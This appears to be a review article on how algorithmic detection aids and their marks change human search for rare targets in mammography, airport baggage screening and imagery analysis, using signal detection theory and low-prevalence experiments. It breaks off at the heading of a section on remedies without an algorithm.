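# How an algorithm's marks change human search for rare targets: evidence from mammography, baggage screening and imagery analysis

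## Background: the search for rare targets and the ways an algorithm can assist

Visual search for rare targets means examining a long run of images, nearly all of them harmless, to find the few that contain something important. Radiologists do it when they read screening mammograms, airport security officers when they inspect X-rays of cabin bags, and imagery analysts when they study satellite or aerial photographs. A target is whatever they are looking for, such as a tumour, a knife or a missile launcher. In all three occupations, an algorithm may now examine the same image as the human and mark, score or sort it. Such an algorithm is called an aid, and a mark is its indication that a place in an image, or the whole image, is suspicious.

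Prevalence, the share of examined cases that contain a target, is very low in these jobs. This matters partly because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and partly because low prevalence changes what the usual accuracy measures mean.

### The three searches

A screening mammogram is an X-ray examination of the breasts of a woman who has no symptoms. The radiologist looks for masses, clusters of tiny calcium specks and distortions of the tissue, then decides whether to call her back for further tests. Normal tissue makes this hard because a mammogram flattens a solid organ into a picture, so strands at different depths can cross and look like a growth (Wolfe, 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). A newer technique, tomosynthesis, produces a stack of thin slices to scroll through, which removes some of that ambiguity but gives the radiologist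 much more to look at. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* puts the number of mammograms in the United States at nearly 40 million a year. Wolfe's figure for North America is three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened, while more recent American data, set out below, show about six.

An airport screener has seconds to decide whether each bag is harmless or needs a secondary search, which typically means a test for traces of explosive and a search by hand (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019, *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*). Prohibited items include guns, knives, explosives, liquids and narcotics, and many of them look quite different in an X-ray image than in the hand. A knife seen end-on, for example, can appear as a short dark line.

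Imagery analysts examine pictures taken from above, sometimes to check a known site for changes and sometimes to search a large area for a site that nobody has located yet. The target may have a fixed shape, like an aircraft on an apron, or it may be a pattern that means something only in context, like freshly dug earth beside a road that leads into a hillside. Prevalence is hard to define here because a "case" could be a whole image, a small tile of it, or a site photographed many times.

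The three groups also differ in what they learn about their mistakes. A missed cancer is usually found eventually, and a cancer registry can match it to the earlier mammogram. Real threats are so rare at the checkpoint that screeners would get hardly any feedback without artificial threats among the bags, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out. An analyst who overlooks a hidden site may never find out.

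Wolfe describes a classification of misses that researchers built from recordings of radiologists' eye movements. In a search error, the eyes never land on the target. In a recognition error, they land on it for less than about half a second. In a decision error, the radiologist looks at the target at length but still does not report it. An aid's mark is an obvious remedy for a search error because it shows the person where to look. It can serve only as a second opinion in the case of a decision error, and the person is free to reject it.

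### Measuring accuracy when targets are rare

Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, included 1,843,591 conventional digital mammograms from five American registries, taken between 2011 and 2018. Scaled down to 1,000 mammograms, their counts come to this:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 5.3 | 97.5 | 102.8 |
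| Not recalled | 0.8 | 896.4 | 897.2 |
| Total | 6.1 | 993.9 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, the figure at the bottom of the first column, is 6.1 in 1,000. Sensitivity, or the hit rate, is the share of cases with a target that the reader calls positive, here 5.3 of 6.1, or 87.6%. Specificity is the share of cases without a target that the reader calls negative, here 90.2%. The recall rate is the share of all screened women whom the radiologist calls back, here 10.3%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive calls that are correct, here 5.2%, so about nineteen of every twenty women recalled did not have cancer.

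The percentage of correct decisions is a nearly useless measure of performance when targets are rare. A radiologist who recalled nobody would be right 99.4% of the time, while the actual radiologists were right 90.2% of the time.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. If *p* is the prevalence, then

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

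If an experimenter raises *p* to one half, perhaps to save time, and sensitivity and specificity stay as in the table, the positive predictive value rises from 5% to 90%, even though the reader is no better at telling cancers from normal cases. Results from test sets with a high proportion of cancers therefore need careful interpretation before anyone applies them to a clinic.

Onega and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer if she received a diagnosis within twelve months of the mammogram and before her next screen. The 0.8 missed cancers are therefore mostly interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a negative reading. Some of them may have been invisible on the original image, and the count excludes any cancer diagnosed more than a year after the mammogram.

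Sensitivity and specificity also trade off against each other. A screener who becomes more willing to say "target" will catch more prohibited items but also stop more harmless bags. Stopping every bag would give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Two equally skilled people can therefore produce different figures because one requires more evidence than the other. Policy can shift the balance for a whole programme. In the screening cohort of *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, two radiologists read each mammogram and a conference settled the doubtful ones. Only 3.1% of women were recalled, and the programme found 5.07 cancers per 1,000. That is roughly one cancer for every six recalls, compared with one in nineteen in the American data, though the populations and reading methods differed as well as the threshold.

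The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve separates skill from threshold. It plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) as the threshold moves from strict to lax. Researchers usually trace it by asking for confidence ratings instead of a yes or no. A seven-step scale gives six thresholds, and so six points on the curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who never errs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen image with a target gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen image without one. But the AUC averages over thresholds nobody would use in practice. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for makers of radiology detection software, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), therefore recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity at the actual recall decision alongside any ROC measure.

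### How the software arrives at a mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious places on an image for a human reader. American clinics began using CAD for mammography in 1998 and adopted it widely. In these early products, a filter first picked out bright specks that might be calcium, and dense patches or radiating lines that might be a mass. The software then measured features of each candidate that engineers had chosen in advance, such as its size, its contrast with the surroundings and the sharpness of its edge. A classifier, tuned on images with known diagnoses, combined the measurements into a single value, and the software marked any candidate above a cut-off. FDA notes that a device may combine several such schemes, each built for one type of abnormality. A cancer that looked like none of the intended types was therefore unlikely to be marked.

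Deep-learning systems, which have since replaced these products, do not use hand-picked measurements. Developers train a neural network on a very large number of mammograms with known outcomes, adjusting its weights until its output separates cancers from normal breasts. The network learns its own features, which can include patterns that no engineer thought to specify, but radiologists often cannot get a useful explanation of why it marked one spot and not another.

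The display has also changed. Early CAD typically marked a place on the image with a symbol and gave the radiologist little indication of how suspicious it was. The current aid in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* displayed a score for the entire examination and prompts giving the location and score of each finding. Examination scores let a programme rank women by suspicion, a ranking it needs in order to decide how much human attention each mammogram gets.

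Both generations need a cut-off, and a lower cut-off marks more targets but also produces more false marks. For aids that mark places, engineers plot this trade-off on the free-response ROC curve, a variant of the ROC curve that shows sensitivity against the number of false marks per set of images.

### Five ways to use an aid

In the simplest arrangement, which radiologists call concurrent reading, the reader can see the algorithm's marks with the image from the start or at any time during the reading. Baggage aids commonly work this way too. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, describe recent X-ray machines that draw a red rectangle around a suspected item. In their simulation, screeners could also choose a less specific warning, which framed the whole bag and left them to find the item themselves.

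Alternatively, the marks appear only after a first unaided look. The radiologist reads the mammogram without the marks, then switches them on and reconsiders. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that the FDA requires this order for mammography in the United States, although FDA guidance also provides for devices that people use concurrently. This order prevents a bright box from pulling the eye away before the search has begun, but it takes longer, and a person who knows the marks are coming may search less carefully the first time. A whole screening programme can follow the same order. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, human readers reached their decision without seeing the aid's output. Senior readers then reviewed the case, with the suspicious regions displayed,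 only if the first readers had decided against recall and the aid had flagged the case.

Some aids show marks only when the searcher asks for them. In one version, which Kunar tested, the searcher can request the marks after looking at the image. In another, the searcher clicks on a spot and the aid assesses only that spot. The second version can help with a doubtful decision, but it cannot direct searchers to places they haven't looked.

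In triage, the aid scores every case before anyone opens the image, and the score determines which cases humans examine or how many humans examine them. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, distinguish schemes in which no human reads the lowest-scoring mammograms from schemes in which every mammogram gets at least one reader and the highest-scoring ones get two. Triage can also happen within a single image. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes "first-reader" use, in which the software picks out candidates and the radiologist then bases the diagnosis on them.

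With automatic decision, the aid's output settles the case. Some triage schemes partly work this way, since a mammogram that skips human reading has in effect received a negative result from the software. Sossavi and colleagues also describe designs that automatically recall women whose scores are at the top of the range. The independent-reader design automates less. It uses the aid in place of one of the two humans who would normally read each mammogram in a double-reading programme. If the aid and the remaining radiologist disagree, another human usually settles the case. A simpler version omits this step and recalls the woman if either result is positive.

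### Four combinations of target and mark

Whatever the arrangement, any given place in an image falls into one of four combinations:

- a target is there and the aid marks it;
- a target is there and the aid does not mark it (an unmarked target);
- something harmless is there and the aid marks it (a false mark);
- there is no target and no mark.

These apply to locations, and one image can contain several at once. In some of the mammograms in Kunar's experiments, for example, the box sits on healthy tissue while the cancer lies elsewhere, so the searcher faces both a false mark and an unmarked target. An aid that flags only the whole image cannot make this combination of errors. But it can flag a bag because of a harmless item when the bag also contains a threat, and a screener who finds a harmless item that might have triggered the flag may stop looking.

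A manufacturer can count these combinations by running the software over images with known contents, without a human reader. The result is the aid's standalone accuracy, which does not determine how well a person will do with the aid. In an invented example, a radiologist working alone finds 88 of 100 cancers. An aid marks 90 of the same 100, including all 12 that she misses, and the 10 it leaves unmarked are among those she would have found. If she acts on every correct mark and searches the rest of each image as carefully as before, she finds all 100. If she dismisses the marks on the 12 difficult cancers, as she may well do when most marks she sees are false, she still finds 88. If she acts on the marks but treats their absence as proof that there is no cancer, she misses the 10 unmarked cancers and finds 90. If she makes both mistakes, she finds 78, ten fewer than she found without help,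 even though the aid's sensitivity is 90% in every case.

The overlap between human and machine errors matters just as much. If the 10 cancers the aid left unmarked had all been among the 12 she missed, even perfect use of the aid would have helped her find only two more. The effect of false marks also depends on how the radiologist responds, since one who rejects them all loses only time, while one who accepts many of them recalls more healthy women.

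The FDA describes the relationship between the software's output and the clinician as "complex", and says it can be altered by when the marks appear, what they look like, how close they are to the abnormality, how many there are, and whether the user knows which abnormalities the software is built to mark. None of these effects shows up in a standalone test of the software. The agency therefore requires makers of the detection aids it classes as medical image analyzers to show that readers perform better with the device. Standalone figures do apply directly when an aid clears a case without a human reading it, because nobody is left to catch what the aid has missed.

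## Theory: what a mark, or its absence, should tell the searcher

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, is the standard mathematics of decisions made on uncertain evidence. It can be used to calculate precisely how much a mark, or its absence, should change a searcher's mind.

### Evidence, d′ and the criterion

In the theory, each case gives the observer an impression that falls somewhere on a scale from "plainly harmless" to "plainly a target". Targets produce stronger impressions on average, but some targets look faint and some harmless things look alarming, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for targets and one for everything else. The observer picks a point on the scale, called the criterion, and says "target" whenever the impression exceeds it.

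Two numbers then describe the observer. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is measured from the midpoint between the peaks, so a positive value means that the observer demands more evidence before saying "target". Both follow from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

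c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The American radiologists whose results appear above had a hit rate of 87.6% and a false-alarm rate of 9.8%, which gives a d′ of about 2.45 and a *c* of 0.07. If they had kept the same d′ and raised *c* to 0.6, they would have recalled only 3.4% of healthy women but found only 73% of the cancers.

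The best place for the criterion depends on how rare targets are and on what each kind of error costs. At any point on the scale, the height of the target curve divided by the height of the other curve is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that impression is with a target than without one. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard result. The observer does best by saying "target" whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds

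β* = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

where *p* is the prevalence. When both curves have the same width, β and *c* are linked by ln β = c × d′.

The National Research Council's *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* (2005) works through an example in which finding a disease early adds half a year of life and a false positive subtracts a twentieth of a year. At a prevalence of 10%, the best threshold is a likelihood ratio of 0.9, and the test catches 80% of cases with a false-positive rate of 17%. At a prevalence of 1%, the best threshold rises to 9.9, and the same test catches 42% of cases with a false-positive rate of 1%. An observer who misses a larger share of rare targets may therefore be responding correctly to their rarity.

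The formula can also be used to estimate how the radiologists weighed missed cancers against unnecessary recalls. Their results imply a β of about 1.2, and at their prevalence (1 − p)/p is 163. If their threshold was the best one, they treated a missed cancer as roughly 140 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. This estimate assumes curves of equal width, which nobody can check from a single pair of rates.

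The theory so far treats a case as one impression and one decision. But a person searching an image makes many decisions, including when to stop looking. The multiple-decision model extends the theory to cover them.

### Ten thousand cases with an aid

Suppose that 10,000 cases contain 50 targets, and that an aid marks 90% of the targets and 10% of everything else.

| | Target | No target | Total | Chance of a target |
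|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 45 | 995 | 1,040 | 4.3% |
| Unmarked | 5 | 8,955 | 8,960 | about 1 in 1,800 |
| All cases | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 | 1 in 200 |

A mark multiplies the odds that a target is present by nine, because the aid is nine times as likely to mark a target as to mark something else. The absence of a mark divides those odds by nine. Because targets are rare, about 22 of every 23 marks are still false.

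The marks divide the cases into two groups with very different prevalence, and the formula for β* applies to each group separately. An ideal user therefore uses a lenient criterion for marked cases and a strict one for unmarked cases. In this example the two thresholds differ by a factor of 81 (nine times nine). Meyer and Kuchar point out that this ratio depends only on the aid's accuracy, and not on prevalence, the user's own skill or the consequences of errors.

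*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the formulas for how well such a user would perform. In this example, the searcher has a d′ of 2.5, about that of the American radiologists, and is assumed to make errors independently of the aid. A miss is assumed to be 199 times as bad as a false alarm, so the best unaided criterion is zero.

| | Alone | With the aid, ideally used |
|---|---|---|
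| Marked targets found, of 45 | 40.2 | 44.3 |
| Unmarked targets found, of 5 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| All targets found, of 50 | 44.7 | 47.5 |
| False alarms, of 9,950 | 1,051 | 502 |

With the aid, the ideal user finds more targets overall and raises fewer than half as many false alarms, but finds only 64% of the unmarked targets, compared with 89% without the aid. So a drop in detection of unmarked targets proves that people are using an aid badly only if the drop is larger than the aid's accuracy warrants.

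The same reasoning applies to effort. A 1 in 1,800 chance of finding a target justifies a shorter look than a 1 in 200 chance. Whether the searcher should skip the look entirely at the lower chance depends on how long it would take and how much harm a missed target would do.

### When an aid raises the hit rate

Real users are not ideal, so it helps to have a test that works however they behave. Let *s* be the sensitivity of the aid, H(marked) the share of marked targets that the person reports, and H(unmarked) the share of unmarked targets that the person reports. The aided hit rate is the average of the two, weighted by how many targets fall into each group:

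H(aided) = s × H(marked) + (1 − s) × H(unmarked)

Suppose that a searcher finds 80% of targets alone. With the aid, the searcher reports 90% of marked targets and 50% of unmarked ones. The aided hit rate is then 0.90*s* + 0.50(1 − *s*), or 0.50 + 0.40*s*, which exceeds 0.80 only if *s* is greater than 0.75. In general, as long as people report marked targets more often than unmarked ones, the aid raises the hit rate if

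s > [H(alone) − H(unmarked)] / [H(marked) − H(unmarked)].

With a sensitivity of 90%, this aid raises the hit rate to 86%. If its sensitivity falls to 70% on a different scanner or population, and the searcher does not adapt, the hit rate drops to 78%, which is lower than the searcher would achieve alone. The break-even point also depends on the searcher's habits. If the searcher comes to trust the aid so much that H(unmarked) falls to 0.20, the aid needs a sensitivity of at least 86% to break even.

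The formula covers only hits. A matching formula covers false alarms, with the aid's false-mark rate in place of *s*. An aid that does not raise the hit rate may still be worth having if it reduces the number of harmless cases that people stop or recall.

### Two reasons for missing unmarked targets

A figure like the 50% above is easy to misread because it has two possible explanations. People may look less carefully, or demand more evidence before reporting a target, when they see no mark. Or the aid may tend to miss the targets that are hard for everyone, so people would have missed many of them even without it.

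An invented example shows how large this second effect can be. Of 1,000 cancers, 800 are plain and 200 are faint. Radiologists working alone find 90% of the plain ones and 40% of the faint ones, for an overall hit rate of 80%. An aid marks 95% of the plain cancers and 70% of the faint ones, for a sensitivity of 90%, leaving 40 plain and 60 faint cancers unmarked. Without the aid, radiologists would find 36 of those plain cancers and 24 of the faint ones, or 60% of the unmarked set. If they find 50% with the aid on, the absence of marks accounts for a loss of ten percentage points. The other twenty points of the gap from 80% arise because the unmarked set has a higher share of faint cancers.

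The proper comparison is therefore between aided and unaided reading of the same unmarked targets. Alternatively, experimenters can choose which targets go unmarked, as Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) did with simulated marks on matched images in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*.

Shared difficulty also limits what an aid can add. If a person and an aid have the same d′ and pool their evidence perfectly, their combined d′ is d′ × √(2/(1 + r)), where *r* is the correlation between their errors of judgement among cases of the same kind. If each has a d′ of 2.5, the combined value is 3.5 when their errors are unrelated and 2.9 when the correlation is 0.5. If the correlation is 1, the aid adds nothing. Meyer and Kuchar assume unrelated errors in their calculations and accept that this probably makes their estimates of the benefit too high.

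### Compliance and reliance

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two kinds of response, which correspond to the user's two criteria. Compliance is acting on a mark, and reliance is taking the absence of a mark to mean that nothing is there. In the theory's terms, compliance is how far the criterion falls after a mark, and reliance is how far it rises when there is none.

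A person can have too much of one and too little of the other, because the right amount of each depends on where the manufacturer sets the aid's cut-off. The three invented aids below distinguish targets from other things almost equally well (each has a d′ of about 2.6), and prevalence is again 1 in 200.

| Cut-off | Targets marked | Other cases marked | Chance of a target after a mark | Chance of a target after no mark |
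|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 98% | 30% | 1.6% | 1 in 7,000 |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 4.3% | 1 in 1,800 |
| Strict | 60% | 1% | 23% | 1 in 490 |

The absence of a mark from the lax aid is strong evidence because it divides the odds of a target by 35, while a mark only triples them. This aid therefore warrants high reliance and low compliance. The strict aid warrants the opposite, because a mark multiplies the odds by 60 but the absence of one divides them by only 2.5. A user who relaxes when there is no mark will miss many of the 40% of targets that the strict aid leaves unmarked.

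When a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, designers have a reason to make an aid mark items even on weak evidence. Almost all the marks the user sees are then false, and the user may begin to dismiss the correct ones too. Matzen and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, report that false alarms and misses both reduce compliance and reliance, but that aids prone to false alarms reduce compliance much more. The effect may not be general. The thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* tested an aid that was right 95% of the time in simulated baggage screening, and found that its false alarms harmed human performance no more than its misses did.

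### Person and aid as one system

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed the human and the alarm together, as a single detector whose two parts monitor partly correlated, noisy channels. They were thinking of factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms. Designers usually set an alarm's cut-off so that the alarm by itself gives the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting is not the best for the combined system, whose performance depends heavily on how the person responds to alarms and how much else the person has to do. The lax aid in the table would give its user about 3,000 marked cases to examine, and the strict one about 130. A user with time for 500 careful examinations could not examine all the cases the lax aid marked, however well the aid performed by itself.

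Meyer and Kuchar calculated the most that a yes-or-no aid can add. If the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1, the best possible combination reaches about 1.3. An aid with a d′ of 0.5 lifts the same person only to 1.08. When the aid has a d′ of 2, the person raises the total to just 2.06. A good approximation is

d′(combined) = √[d′(person)² + d′(aid)² − 0.3 × d′(person) × d′(aid)].

The last term accounts for the information lost by reducing the aid's evidence to a yes or a no. Without that loss, a searcher and an aid that each have a d′ of 1 would together reach 1.41, which is the theoretical argument for showing users a score instead of a bare mark.

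These are upper limits, and Meyer and Kuchar also varied how much weight the user gives the aid. Too little weight moves performance back towards that of the person alone, and too much moves it towards that of the aid alone. Which mistake is worse depends on whether the person or the aid is better at the task. A person who trusts a poor aid too much can end up doing worse than with no aid, while a person who overrules a very good aid too often does worse than the aid alone. When the person and the aid have similar ability, combining them offers the largest potential gain and the smallest potential loss.

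### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how much of the possible benefit people obtain from a decision aid. In three experiments, 113 adults recruited at an Australian university judged whether images made of random blue and orange dots contained more of one colour or the other. The task was hard because the split was 52 to 48. On some blocks of trials, an aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer before the image appeared. Participants knew the aid's accuracy and learned after every trial whether they had been right.

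With the aid, participants' hit rate rose from about 82% to 90% and their false-alarm rate fell from about 14% to 9%, counting "orange" as the target. The average gain in d′ was 0.54, but an ideal user with two criteria, one for each of the aid's answers, would have gained a further 0.69. Participants also fell 0.29 short of a much simpler policy, leaving every decision to whichever was more accurate, the person or the aid. They moved their criterion in the right direction after each of the aid's answers, but only about half as far as they should have (to −0.54 and 0.60, where the best values were −1.19 and 1.19).

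In two of the experiments, participants also saw a number showing how strong the aid's evidence was. In principle this should have allowed much better performance, but they did no better with the number than without it. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that participants ignored it to save effort.

Another explanation fits the data equally well. Instead of shifting a criterion, people might give in to the aid on some fixed proportion of the trials where they disagree with it. A person who shifts a criterion will still overrule the aid when the evidence in the image is strong, while someone who gives in at random will discard good evidence. Bartlett and McCarley favour the partial shift because the random account fits only if people's rates of giving in are spread evenly between never and always, which they find implausible. The experiments do not settle which explanation is right.

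Later work has found the same shortfall with other tasks. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, by Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, reanalysed five experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. People with an aid consistently did worse than the aid alone. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when help would have been most useful. People generally give good aids too little weight, but they give worthless ones too much. Meyer and Kuchar's review includes experiments in which participants kept responding to warnings that carried no information.

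The finding that people give good aids too little weight may not extend to radiologists and screeners. Bartlett and McCarley's participants used an aid that was nearly always right, in a task where blue and orange were about equally common. If the same aid were used where only one case in 200 contained a target, only about 6% of its marks would be correct. The ideal shift in the criterion would be just as large, but users would find that almost every mark was wrong, and would rarely get the immediate feedback that might correct their impression of the aid.

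The dot images also involved no search, because the evidence was spread over the whole picture. A mark on an X-ray shows the person where to look, which can improve the evidence itself as well as lower the criterion. Meyer and Kuchar describe an early experiment in which people looked for one longer line among sixteen, arranged in four groups. Some cues warned only that a long line might be present, and others pointed to the group that was supposed to contain it. People responded to both kinds, but only the cues that gave a location made their detection more accurate.

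## Experiments on how rarity raises the rate of misses

An ideal observer and people searching without an aid both miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists first saw this in vigilance tasks, in which someone monitors a display for occasional brief signals. People can miss a brief signal because their attention is elsewhere when it appears, but an X-ray image stays on the screen until the searcher decides. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested whether rarity would still cause misses when people could look for as long as they liked.

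In one experiment, volunteers untrained in screening looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of other objects, which imitated the clutter of an X-ray. According to Kunar, they missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. (Wolfe's later review gives the lowest prevalence as 2%.) False alarms became less common as misses increased. At 1% prevalence, 2,000 images contain only 20 targets, so measuring the miss rate takes many images. Researchers therefore usually run these experiments with volunteers, who have more time than radiologists.

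Whether 30% is too many misses depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The formula for β* implies that an ideal observer with a d′ of 2.5 would miss about 72% of targets at a prevalence of 1% if the two errors were equally bad, and about 11% if a miss were 99 times as bad.

### Why people miss rare targets

One possible cause is haste. People who have pressed the "no target" key hundreds of times may press it again before they can stop themselves. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let participants correct their last response and found that they could catch their mistakes. Many had seen the target but answered too fast. Such slips are probably less likely in radiology, where writing a report takes much longer than pressing a key. But haste is not the whole explanation, because Kunar cites several later experiments in which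 rarity still raised the miss rate after the researchers had removed these slips.

Wolfe and Van Wert tested the same idea by putting a target in 98% of simulated bags, so that "target" became the habitual answer. If habit alone made people hasty, participants should have given that answer faster than usual. They did not, but they did raise more false alarms, as they would if they had started to require less evidence. Schneier (2010) reproduces part of the study's abstract in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*.

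Wolfe and Van Wert proposed the multiple-decision model instead. In this model, a searcher examines items one at a time and decides whether each is a target. After rejecting an item, the searcher decides whether to keep looking or give up on the image. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they call an item a target, and they stop searching sooner.

Eye-movement recordings support both parts. Kunar describes an experiment by Rich and colleagues in which people made fewer eye movements when targets were rare, and more often failed to look at the target. Early stopping would produce these search errors. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, review other recordings in which people who did look at a rare target were also more likely to reject it. *No stone unturned* (2026) adds that people spend less time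 examining each object when targets are rare, so some of these rejections may come from hurried inspection as well as a stricter standard.

A pair of experiments separates the two decisions without an eye tracker. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prevalence effect disappeared when Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target. They could not answer "no target", so they could not give up early or reject every item. Gillies and Kosovicheva then added a second question, whether the chosen item was a target, and the effect came back. Because people had already chosen an item by then, this suggests that they require stronger evidence to call an item a target when targets are rare.

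The largest statistical summary, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), combined 62 comparisons of a low prevalence (1% to 30%) with one near 50%, drawn from 29 publications. It also found that people used a stricter criterion at low prevalence, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their d′ did not change reliably. The shift in criterion was larger when the two prevalences were further apart, and it did not differ reliably between professionals and novices.

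However, these whole-image measures cannot show which part of the model is responsible, because stopping early affects them in much the same way as a stricter criterion. Someone who stops early inspects fewer items, and so has fewer chances both to find a target and to raise a false alarm. The average shift may also be overestimated, because small studies found larger shifts than big ones. This can happen when weak results go unpublished, although Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are the more likely reason. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data, and few concerned a prevalence below 1%, where real screening takes place.

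When experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right, the shift was almost one standard deviation larger than when they gave no feedback. At low prevalence, most of that feedback confirms that there was no target, so people probably learn to expect none. Caruso and colleagues describe two recent experiments, one on road hazards and one on cancerous blood cells, in which low prevalence made people clearly more cautious only if they received feedback. The blood-cell experiment included experts. Radiologists and screeners seldom learn at once whether they were right, so laboratory results may overstate the effect in their work.

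Two studies challenge the model itself. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) rejects early stopping as the explanation when people search displays that change as they watch. Dewis and colleagues propose that people miss rare targets mainly because they get bored and think about something else. They had 60 people search online for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of displays. After one in four trials, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and on trials with a target, minds wandered more often in the low-prevalence group. Adding prevalence to statistical models that already included mind wandering did little to improve predictions of who would miss a target.

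Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains much of the prevalence effect but not all of it, and even this may overstate its role. Prevalence still had an effect of its own when they estimated both influences together. People also answered "no target" more slowly when their minds wandered but faster when targets were rare, so inattention cannot explain the early stopping. And because the experimenters asked about mind wandering rather than inducing it, something else, such as fatigue, could have caused both the wandering and the misses.

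### Radiologists, screeners and players of a mobile game

Evidence from radiologists is more relevant than another experiment with letters, but much harder to get. A laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not affect radiologists' AUC. A reanalysis by the same team showed that the radiologists' confidence ratings changed with prevalence, which is consistent with a shift in their criterion.

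Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect of rarity in a working clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones into the screening workload of a large American hospital, under fictitious names. This raised prevalence only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, and none reported noticing that a case had been inserted. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists each read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, at a prevalence of 50%.

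| | In the clinic (about 1% prevalence) | In the laboratory (50% prevalence) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases called abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false positives was not. Of the 15 cancers that readers in the clinic had missed, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one found each of the other eight. Marks from an early CAD system accompanied the images, but they did not prevent the extra misses.

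The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful, and so cannot explain why they did better there. But the radiologists were also free of the ordinary pressures of a clinic, and knowing that they were being tested may have made them more willing to report something.

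More than the criterion seems to have changed. By the formulas for d′ and *c*, the criterion was 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, a shift in the expected direction. But d′ was also lower in the clinic, at 1.37 compared with 1.79. If only the criterion had moved, the clinic would have called about 10% of normal cases abnormal instead of 20%. With 50 normal cases, that is a difference of five mammograms, which could be due to chance.

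The six readers were also a small group, made up of those who happened to be available. Each of the 100 inserted cases was read only once in the clinic, and these six did 41 of those readings. Evans and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the six only with themselves, but that comparison is weak because it rests on so few readings. Wolfe has suggested that rarity might account for perhaps half of the cancers missed in screening. That is a reasonable guess given the drop in misses from 30% to 12%, but it assumes that prevalence caused the whole difference, and the study used fairly subtle cancers.

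There is less evidence on airport screeners. Wolfe reports that he, Brunelli and colleagues found a similar prevalence effect in newly trained screeners in 2013. This shows that initial training does not remove the effect, but not how years of checkpoint work affect it.

Mitroff and Biggs's *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014) avoided the shortage of trials by using data from millions of trials in *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players search bags for illegal items. The game had 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those 30 items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

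The game data suggest that people respond to the frequency of each kind of target as well as to the frequency of targets overall. Mitroff and Biggs give the clinical example of architectural distortion, a sign of breast cancer that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. A radiologist could therefore be reasonably alert to cancer in general and still miss an unusual form of it. But players may have missed the rare items because they had hardly ever seen them and did not know what they looked like. The very rare items may also have been harder to see.

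### Remedies without an algorithm

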